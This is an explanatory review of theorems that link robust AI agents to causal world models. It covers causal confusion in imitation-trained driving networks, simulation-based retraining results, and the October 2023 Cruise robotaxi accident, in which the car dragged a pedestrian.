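- Theorem 2 concerns agents whose regret is at most δ under every such mixture. The recovered probabilities P′ then satisfy |P′(v_i | pa_i) − P(v_i | pa_i)| ≤ γ(δ) for each variable v_i given its direct causes pa_i. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small.
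- Theorem 3 is the converse. If a model includes all common causes and its probabilities are off by at most a small ε, one can compute policies from it whose regret grows linearly in ε. This works for any utility function over the same variables.

The theorems hold for "almost all" diagrams, meaning that a diagram picked at random has zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable change only the spread of another and never the average utility.

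The sign shows how regret makes the observer's estimate less precise. If the agent may have regret of up to 0.05, it can choose wrongly wherever the two actions are within 0.05 of each other, so it may switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656. The observer's estimate of p then lies between 0.76 and 0.84, which is easily precise enough to show that frost matters. But a weaker cause, such as one that raised the chance of ice only from 60% to 62%, could be too small to detect within this error, so the graph in Theorem 2 may lack some weak arrows.

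Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. As they loosened the regret bound, they measured how often the recovered graph was wrong and how far off the recovered probabilities were, and compared both with random guessing. The simulation showed that the method can recover the model in practice, but the test was very small, since two variables allow only three graphs (an arrow in either direction or no arrow).

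The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Even unlimited records of ordinary nights fit both directions of the arrow, so no training method that uses only those records can guarantee low regret under all the shifts. If one could, the observer could work out the direction from the trained agent, which is impossible because the records don't determine it. Data from shifted conditions, or extra assumptions about the form of the equations, can determine the direction.

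### Told about the shift, and modelled by whom?

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a commentary written during a research fellowship, praises the result but objects that its agent is unrealistic. Real agents detect changes through sensors that are part of the world, but this one is given a description of the intervention from outside. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt using only its sensors could ignore the description, so the theorem applies to it too.

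The reply is correct, but it makes the theorem harder to use. The sign cannot detect that somebody has heated the bridge, so without the description it would not have low regret and the theorem would not apply to it. The muddy car's runtime monitor had the same weakness.

The commentary's other objection is to the term "world model", which ordinarily means a part of the system that the system uses to make decisions. The theorem concerns only behaviour. It shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model over variables the outsider has chosen, and different variables would produce a different model. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a utility function from a person's bets without showing that the person's brain contains one.

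Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is compatible with this objection. An enormous table listing the best action for every mixture of shifts would qualify. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a model that an engineer can open and inspect, such as the seven-variable model of the muddy car.

### Many goals instead of many environments

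Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study a different kind of competence, the ability to pursue many goals in a single, unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each next state with some probability P. The paper calls the table of all these probabilities a world model.

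Goals are sequences of sub-goals, and the depth n is the length of the longest sequence the agent can handle. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is therefore a relative failure rate, not a difference in utility.

A robot's choices between goals can reveal the probabilities it faces. Suppose its grip on a cup holds with probability 0.9, and it must choose between two goals. Both involve gripping the cup 100 times, but one requires the grip to hold at most k times and the other more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the goals. A competent robot should choose "more than k" for k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 upwards. An observer can infer the 0.9 from the value of k at which the robot switches, even if the robot is a neural network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

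Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a probability recovered this way is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.9, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.045. The error shrinks as the depth n grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its relative failure rate stays below a fixed level on long enough goals.

The bound is less informative for rare events. Suppose the cup shatters in one grip in a thousand. With the same n and δ, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the robot may behave exactly as if cups never shattered. The bound drops to 0.001 only if the robot can handle goals of more than 2,200 steps. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions, but safety engineers care most about the rare ones.

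The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. A robot that only has to achieve something with its next action needs to know which action is likelier to work, but not how likely. Gripping a cup is a better way to hold it than waving at it, whether the grip works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted agent that is optimal for every possible value of a transition probability, so the true value cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Agents need a model when they have to weigh one long plan against another. A simple emergency brake that reacts to whatever is directly ahead may therefore work well without a world model.

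In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience and then extracted their models. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the condition is unrealistic for any agent operating in a large world. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses deterministically and considers only the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some depth at which it exceeds that rate on at least one goal. This result is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. But it is a good reason not to describe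 an agent as competent at everything.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For the robot's grip, with the same n and δ, their error bound is about 0.017 instead of 0.045. For the shattering cup it is about 0.006, which is still useless. They also prove that a model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ from reality outside the certified transitions. Their main algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks that the agent's choices agree with it, so an engineer could use it to test whether a robot has learned a known fact about wet floors, but not to discover an unknown one.

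### Average performance, randomness and hidden states

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops several of these conditions at once. The agent may choose at random, and its regret has to be low only on average over a set of test goals. The goals are again bets on whether a transition happens at most k times or more than k times in n attempts.

The argument starts with a single bet in which one side wins with probability 75% and the other with 25%. An agent that picks the worse side gives up two thirds of its best possible chance of winning. If it picks the worse side with probability w, its relative regret is 0.667w, so keeping regret to at most 0.05 requires w to be at most 0.075. More generally, if the winning probabilities in every bet are at least γ away from 1/2 and relative regret is at most δ, then w is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The agent's choices are less informative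 when bets are closer to even, because picking the worse side adds little regret. About t√n of the n + 1 possible values of k can fall in this near-even range, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Together these bound the average error of the recovered probabilities by t/√n + δ/c, plus a term of order 1/n that the following figures ignore. With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. For an average regret of δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25. For n = 10,000 it is 0.017 + 0.075, or about 0.09. Longer goals shrink only the first term. At this γ, the second stays at 0.075 unless the agent's average regret falls. Raising γ to 0.4 lowers the bound slightly, to about 0.086 for n = 10,000.

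Whether an average error of 0.09 is small depends on the number of states. With 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Estimating every one of them as zero would therefore give an average error of only 0.05. An agent that always bet on "at most k", without having learned anything, would have an average regret of about 0.05 or less. At this level of regret the theorem implies nothing about an environment of 20 states, and a street has far more. The regret has to be far below one divided by the number of states for the bound to be informative.

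Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the world, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van. The latest camera image shows only the van, just as it would if no child had been there. A car that remembers the child should bet that somebody will step out, while a car that saw an empty pavement should bet against it. A system that acts on the latest image alone has to make the same bet in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

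Nayebi's memory theorem shows that average regret is at least s × c/2 if a share s of the test cases consists of such pairs, merged in the system's memory although they call for opposite bets at odds of at least 75 to 25. With s = 30% this minimum is 0.1, so any system with less regret must keep at least some of these histories separate in memory. In this sense, competence requires a belief-like memory of things that are out of sight. But if the pairs make up only 0.1% of the cases, the minimum regret from forgetting every hidden child is about 0.0003.

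Such a memory comes close to meeting the other half of the claim, that a machine needs to represent its own uncertainty, but does not fully meet it. Simple bets reveal only which outcome a system treats as more likely. Nayebi shows that a system can make the same bets in two worlds, and bet perfectly in both, even if the chance of the same event is, say, 60% in one and 90% in the other. Recovering the actual probability requires offering the bet against lotteries with many different odds. Even then, the theorem recovers only a prediction about the world, and does not show that the system can tell when its predictions have stopped being reliable.

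### What follows for a car

The 2024 theorems assume that an agent's decisions do not change its environment, so they do not apply directly to driving. When a car brakes, for example, the car behind it brakes too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that under this assumption there is "no chain of consequences to reason through", but most of driving consists of such chains. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, considers the assumption so restrictive that the theorems cover only a very limited set of tasks.

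Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does so, which means the result could in principle cover driving. The conditions are still demanding. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a car that affects lane occupancy and other drivers' behaviour. That version's algorithm requires a perfect agent and an observer who already knows which variables the agent's decision affects directly and with what probabilities. For a car, that includes how other drivers react when it brakes, which is a large part of what an engineer would like to find out.

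A more serious problem is that the theorems assume the agent does well under every mixture of local shifts, including changes to variables it cannot observe. Nobody has shown this for any vehicle. Even if an engineer could show it, the theorems would add little to the safety case, because they infer a causal model from good performance, and good performance in all those conditions is most of what the case has to establish. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still encode some causal knowledge, but an incomplete model may lack the part that the car needs.

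A car can also have low regret and still be dangerous. Suppose a trip scores 1 if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise, and the best possible driver never collides. A regret of 0.01 then means one collision per hundred trips. A car that makes 10 km trips would need a regret of about 0.000003 to match the benchmark assumed earlier of one collision in 3.85 million km. Nayebi also averages regret across situations, which makes the problem worse. A car that drives perfectly except in one situation in 10,000, where it always crashes, has an average regret of 0.0001. One could give collisions a much larger negative score, but the theorem would then require low regret on that scale, which is just as hard to demonstrate.

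An extracted model would be little help to accident investigators. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not settle what would have happened after a different action. The proof compares two possible worlds in which a hidden coin influences the machine's next state. In the first, heads leads to state 1 and tails to state 0, whatever the machine does. In the second, heads leads to state 1 after action A and to state 0 after action B, and tails does the reverse. Both actions lead to state 1 half the time in both worlds. But if action A has just led to state 1, action B would also have done so only in the first world. The extracted model is the same in both worlds, so it reaches Pearl's level of intervention but not that of counterfactuals.

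Even for interventions, Nayebi has to assume that observed frequencies are close to the effects of imposed actions. That assumption fails for the braking log when the hazard wasn't recorded.

### Two camps, the same theorems

Advocates of causal models can cite Richens and Everitt, who conclude that causal world models are "a necessary ingredient for robust and general AI". They can also cite Theorem 3, which shows that an accurate causal model is enough to compute good policies, even for goals the agent wasn't trained for. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the explicit version of this position, in which the agent itself keeps a causal diagram of its environment.

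Advocates of scale can cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, that developers should stop worrying about structure and train on more varied experience. The result holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training, so a network that becomes robust enough will have acquired the causal knowledge without anyone writing down a causal graph.

Because an agent that can handle long and varied goals must learn a world model, Richens and colleagues see less reason to prefer designs that try to do without one, and more reason to build the model explicitly. But they also suggest that engineers could instead extract a model from a capable network after training and use it to check the network's plans, which would provide the world model that Guaranteed Safe AI requires. They acknowledge proving only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Extraction would also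 be difficult for a car, because it requires thousands of hypothetical queries about goals such as skidding at most three times in a hundred attempts, and driving networks do not normally accept such queries.

The theorems support the advocates of scale in that engineers do not have to build causal structure in, since any method that achieves robust performance will do. They also support the causal camp, because some kinds of data will not produce that structure however much there is. Unlimited records of ordinary nights would not have been enough even for the sign.

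The theorems do not show which route to robust performance is easiest, and it may still be explicit causal structure. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned models with and without a causal graph on matched data. When the agents could observe everything, the graph had no direct effect on accuracy. It limited the spread of errors when the agents could observe only part of the scene, and it helped when the layout of the environment changed, and cars on public roads face both conditions.

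## Imitation-trained drivers that learn the wrong cause

Recordings of human driving show which sights accompany braking, but not which of those sights made the driver brake, so a network that copies the driver can learn to brake in response to the wrong one. The icy-bridge sign's records have a similar gap.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light. Two identical networks are trained by behavioural cloning, or learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's view. The first network gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light comes on only after somebody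 brakes.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours the light. Suppose a log records ten moments a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light shows whether the brake was on a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong twice a minute, once when braking starts and once when it ends, so it is right for 598 of 600 moments, or 99.7%. A network that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 2% of moments is right 98% of the time. Training therefore selects the rule based on the light, even though a car following it would never brake for anyone. Ten times as many recordings would not help, because the rule would still be right 99.7% of the time.

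In the earlier braking log, the camera missed a hazard. Here the pedestrian is visible to the network, but the extra information causes the failure. What happened a moment ago influences both the light and the expert's next action, so the two are correlated in the recordings. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, and that correlation no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues treat this change as an intervention on what the driver observes. They prove, under mild assumptions, that predicting the expert's actions under such interventions requires the correct causal graph.

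They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks (driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. In each, they gave one network the expert's previous action as an extra input, either as a number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Networks without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

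In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a network that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when it controlled the car, it drove about half as far as the other network and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the results varied widely.

### Choosing a causal graph by experiment

De Haan and colleagues propose training a driver for every possible causal graph and then finding out which one drives best. Each observed variable either influences the expert's action or does not, so n variables allow 2ⁿ graphs. Three variables, such as a pedestrian, a dashboard light and a road sign, allow eight. A single network can cover all of them. During training, the program picks a graph at random, sets the variables it excludes to zero, and gives the network a list of the excluded variables. The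 trained network can then drive as if any subset of the variables were the true causes.

The program then intervenes by picking a graph, letting the corresponding driver complete a run, and recording its total reward. A driver that uses only the light never brakes and scores badly. After each run, a linear regression estimates how much each variable contributes to the reward, and the program picks promising graphs more often. Treating the contributions as separate avoids testing every graph, of which there are about a billion for 30 variables. Alternatively, the program can query the expert about what to do in situations where the candidate drivers disagree most.

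After tens of runs in the two control tasks, the method had found the correct causes and performed almost as well as the networks without the extra input. It also needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done, and the learner trains on the corrections. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to reach similar rewards. But DAgger does not use a graph, and both methods depend on letting the learner act. Knowing the possible graphs mainly reduced the amount of experimenting needed.

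The remedy also needs variables that correspond to separate things in the world. Individual pixels don't, so for the Atari games another network first compressed the images into 30 or 50 numbers. When the researchers deliberately mixed together the variables of the hill task, a much simpler setting than a street, the reward with expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objected that the remedy had worked only in simplified environments where the researchers had added the misleading variable themselves. It focused on "copycat" drivers, which see several past moments and learn to repeat their last action. Because the shortcut to suppress was known in advance, it could use a simpler method that did not require the driver to act during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer,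 Bai and colleagues, 2023) found misleading variables by varying the starting state of a task, without consulting the expert. It demonstrated this only on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm.

The problem also appears in realistic simulated driving, as Codevilla and colleagues (2019) confirmed. Imitation-trained drivers that received their own speed as an input tended to stay stopped, because in the recordings a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. In the CausalAgents test (2022) of networks that forecast how road users will move, deleting road users who had no influence on the driver still changed the forecasts.

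Driving networks have improved a great deal since those experiments, but the problem remains. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Its examples include general-purpose robots that tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction they receive. It also notes that one earlier paper rejected causal confusion as the diagnosis and instead blamed distribution shift caused by feedback from the learner's own actions. The two diagnoses overlap, since the dashboard light misleads the network only after that shift, but they suggest different repairs, either finding the right causes or collecting data from the states the learner actually reaches.

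### Current drivers on unfamiliar roads

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much current driving networks depend on shortcuts. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, the most widely used research simulator for driving. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation. The other has the same road and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or a standard roadworks barrier with an unfamiliar obstacle. The changed routes cover 17 new kinds of scenario. Each pair therefore works like an intervention, and the difference in scores measures the effect of the change.

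Seven learned models averaged a 63% success rate on the familiar routes and 48% on the changed ones. The paper's headline figure, a 22.8% drop, is the average relative loss (the absolute loss is 15 percentage points). Models that did better on the familiar routes did not have smaller drops on the changed ones.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
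| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |

PlanT 2.0 shows most clearly that poor perception is not the only problem, because the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects. It scored 100 out of 100 on a roadworks scenario, but 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the lane. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for anything that blocks the road. In one test, TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner as well as cameras, recognised a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

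The four strongest models lost the most, about 54% of their combined score, when the changed route required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. All four fell from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually one with a photograph of a street on it. SimLingo collided in 87% of runs where pedestrians walked along its lane, often after describing them as a car or a cyclist.

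The drivers coped much better when they only had to slow down or stop for something whose appearance had changed, losing about 7%. They also mostly ignored irrelevant objects, such as roadworks in the next lane, although PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way. On this kind of test, current drivers look less fragile than the CausalAgents result might suggest.

A hand-written, rule-based driver succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. The researchers had extended its rules to handle these scenarios, and it too received exact information from the simulator, so its scores show that the routes are passable but not that rules generalise better than learning. Gerstenecker and colleagues also do not claim that the scores carry over to real roads. CARLA has a limited set of objects and situations, so a network trained there has more opportunity to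 memorise them than one trained on millions of real streets.

### Better demonstrations

A driver trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cause when the expert it copies has information it lacks. Researchers who use the CARLA simulator often train a student network to imitate an expert program that reads the simulator's internal state. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The student's cameras show only the van, so it cannot learn the real reason for braking and may associate it with something else. The hidden pedestrian is like the unrecorded hazard in the braking log, and the simulator can generate any number of such cases.

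In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) removed much of this mismatch by restricting the expert. It no longer reacted to road users outside the student's view, it slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and it braked near visible hazards instead of relying on exact knowledge of other cars' speeds. The expert's own driving scores stayed about the same, but an unchanged student network trained on its demonstrations scored 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres, up from 22.5. On routes of about 150 metres, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

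The student also tended to steer straight at its next navigation point, even through traffic. In the demonstrations, the expert was always on its route, so heading for the point was nearly always right. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network receives the point and also gave it the previous and following points. These changes raised the score on the longer routes to 42.1. A larger network with more data and better sensors scored 62, compared with 73 for the expert.

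These improvements came from engineers thinking about what caused the expert to brake or turn, not from giving the student a causal graph. The result supports the view that engineers need causal understanding more than it supports putting a causal model in the car. However, in a town absent from the training data, the final system scored only 4.0 on a related measure, compared with 14.7 when training included that town and 58.5 for the older expert program. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between student and expert to imitation itself, and suggest closed-loop practice as the next step.

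### Practice instead of a graph

The strongest reply that advocates of learning from data have to de Haan and colleagues is closed-loop training, in which the network's own actions determine what it sees next. A network that waits for the dashboard light before braking hits simulated pedestrians and loses reward, whereas one that responds to the pedestrians does not. Each attempt is an intervention, because the network sets the brake itself instead of watching an expert set it. With enough varied attempts, the misleading correlation stops being useful, and nobody has to draw a causal graph or know that the light was the problem.

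*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to train a driving network for dangerous situations that would be unsafe to practise in a real car. The method starts with a network trained by imitation and finds recorded scenes in which its planned path would hit something or leave the road. It rebuilds those scenes in three dimensions, so that a simulator can render what the cameras would see if the car took a different path. A learned traffic model then varies what the other vehicles do. Finally, the method trains the network further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for avoiding collisions, driving smoothly and making progress, and penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour.

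The researchers first tested this on 288 difficult four-second scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs. The original network got through 73.7% of them without a collision or leaving the road, and the retrained one through 88.9%. Other versions of the training show what made the difference:

| Further training | Success on difficult scenes | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
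| Ordinary logs | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Difficult logs | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Practice without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full method | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Extra training on ordinary driving made the network slightly worse in these scenes, and training on the difficult recordings alone did not help. The synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method did, but the network made far less progress along the road, and a car can avoid many collisions by barely moving. Only the full method greatly improved safety without that loss of progress.

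Li, Chen and colleagues say on their project page that the gain equals that from 14 times more pre-training data. That number is an extrapolation, because the largest data set they tried was only about twice the size of the one used for the retrained network. The main text of the paper gives a more cautious figure of roughly ten times. They did observe directly that practice helped more than doubling the data, which is a substantial result.

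The second headline figure is a 45.5% reduction in simulated collisions with vehicles cutting into the car's lane, across 643 test cases. It comes from a production driving system made by Huawei and trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%, and those at intersections by 24.1%. In about 11,000 ordinary scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with stationary objects by 20.0%. Practice on rare scenes also helped in common ones, but the typical improvement was well below 45%.

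On real roads in Shanghai, the retrained system drove about 200 km without a human having to take over, while the original needed one intervention. This is very little evidence, because a system that needs an intervention every 200 km on average has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without one.

*Apollo World* (2026) also suggests that copying people more closely is not the same as driving more safely. Supervised closed-loop training reduced the average distance between a driving network's planned paths and the recorded ones from 0.79 to 0.74 metres, but lowered its collision rate only from 1.60% to 1.51%. Reinforcement learning left the distance at 0.78 metres and cut the collision rate to 0.60%. These figures come from offline evaluation, not from cars on the road.

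### Where the interventions come from

A driver that practices in simulation doesn't need an internal causal graph, but the simulator has to get the consequences of actions right. The simulator in *World Engine* keeps each vehicle separate from the background, so it can move or delete one without changing the rest of the scene. Engineers also choose the rewards. Much of the causal knowledge has therefore moved from the driver to the simulator and the rewards, where people can still inspect some of it.

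Errors in the simulator can produce new shortcuts. *Apollo World* replayed a set of recorded conflicts in simulation. When the other road users followed their recorded paths, every case ended in a collision, but when they could react, 93.7% ended without one. A network that practises among road users who always make way could learn to rely on them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that a training simulator must preserve what affects driving, including collisions, other road users' reactions and violations of traffic rules, because realistic images alone are not enough. The survey describes the area as still at an early stage.

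*World Engine* has this weakness too. Its images deteriorate when the simulated car strays far from the recorded path, and its traffic model is less accurate for pedestrians and cyclists. It also cannot discover a type of danger that never appears in the logs. If no recorded car had mud on its lens, an engineer would have to think of that danger to train the network on it, or to include it in an explicit causal graph.

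### Do causal features transfer better?

The causal remedy rests on the idea that the true causes of an outcome should still predict it when other conditions change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education and similar subjects, none of which involved driving. For each task, they sorted the available variables by whether they plausibly caused the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained models on one group and tested them on another. In the diabetes task, the groups differed by race.

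In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both on the original group and on the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causes-only models when the group changed. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved predictions for the new group, and specialised causal learning methods did no better than ordinary ones. Nastl and Hardt say that these results do not contradict the theory, which guarantees only the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes, and only if the variables include all the direct causes. They conclude that real data rarely meet the theory's assumptions and that it is now up to advocates of causal methods to find data sets where those methods perform better.

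Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the test did not isolate stable causes. In the three data sets with the largest gaps, many of the variables labelled as causes changed sharply between groups in how they related to the outcome, which suggests wrong labels or hidden common causes. Many of the other variables had stable relationships with the outcome, so a model that ignored them lost useful information.

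They support this with an artificial example, simplified here. Let the outcome be y = x + s·r + noise, where x is a cause, r is a non-causal variable, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. In training, s = 1. A model that uses both variables learns to predict x + r and has an average squared error of 1, while a model that uses only x has an error of 2. If s becomes −1 in the new environment, the first model's error rises to 5 and the second's stays at 2. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model is more accurate only if s falls below half its training value.

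*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) proves a related result for linear models when a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidate models, and the examples help to pick the best. If the candidates' errors differ by Δ, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a handful of examples is enough for causal knowledge to help. When Δ is too small for the number of examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit the difference.

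These results are evidence against a general rule restricting drivers to causal inputs, but causal confusion can still be harmful. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, a prediction about diabetes did not change the patient's next test result, whereas a driver's actions change what it sees next. The dashboard light stops being a useful cue for when to brake once the network controls the brake. The brake lights of the car in front are also an effect of braking, not a cause, but they remain reliable whoever is driving behind, and a network that ignored them would drive worse.

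## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023

Most of the driving failures described so far happened in simulation. But on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian on a street in San Francisco, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. The taxi's software combined learned components with hand-written rules, so the accident is relevant to both sides of the dispute.

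The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a heavily redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report on the company, and draws harsher conclusions. Koopman, who originated the UL 4600 standard, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

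### The accident second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan in the next lane set off together when their light turned green. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

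| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
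| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Between the two stops the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Neither Exponent nor Cruise asked whether a causal model or a measure of uncertainty would have prevented the harm, so any answer is an inference from the timeline. It is also a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, and it assumes that the Nissan and the pedestrian would have moved the same way whatever the robotaxi did.

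### The collision in the next lane

A learned model predicted where each road user would go. By 4.8 seconds before contact, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between the two. Exponent found that the software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian.

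Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Human drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed at least 1.1 seconds to brake. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available. But Exponent also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided the impact. Koopman emphasises this result.

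A rough calculation supports Koopman. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. At 17.6 mph, a car braking at a moderate 3 m/s² stops in about 10 metres. A one-second delay before braking would add another 8 metres, so the robotaxi would still have stopped in time.

An explicit causal model could have helped here if it allowed for one road user hitting another and changing where both went next. Representing uncertainty could also have helped, because a pedestrian stranded between moving cars might do almost anything, and a planner that accounted for this would have had a reason to slow down. An even simpler remedy would have been to follow California law, which requires drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its learned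 model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

More data would probably have helped least, because recordings of pedestrians thrown from one lane into another are rare. Cruise employees reviewing the accident called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Engineers who thought so might well have left it out of a causal graph too. Koopman (2024) replies in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that designers who cannot predict where a struck pedestrian will land can still make the car slow down when a collision nearby looks likely.

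### Losing track of a person on the ground

The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Just before the robotaxi hit her, most of her body was hidden from the laser sensors that its collision detection system relied on. They picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. A wide-angle camera on the robotaxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the moment it hit her until its final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

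Koopman infers that the training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under the car. The most direct fix would be to add such images, which engineers could stage with dummies. But the fix would be narrow, because only the next victim's sleeve might be visible.

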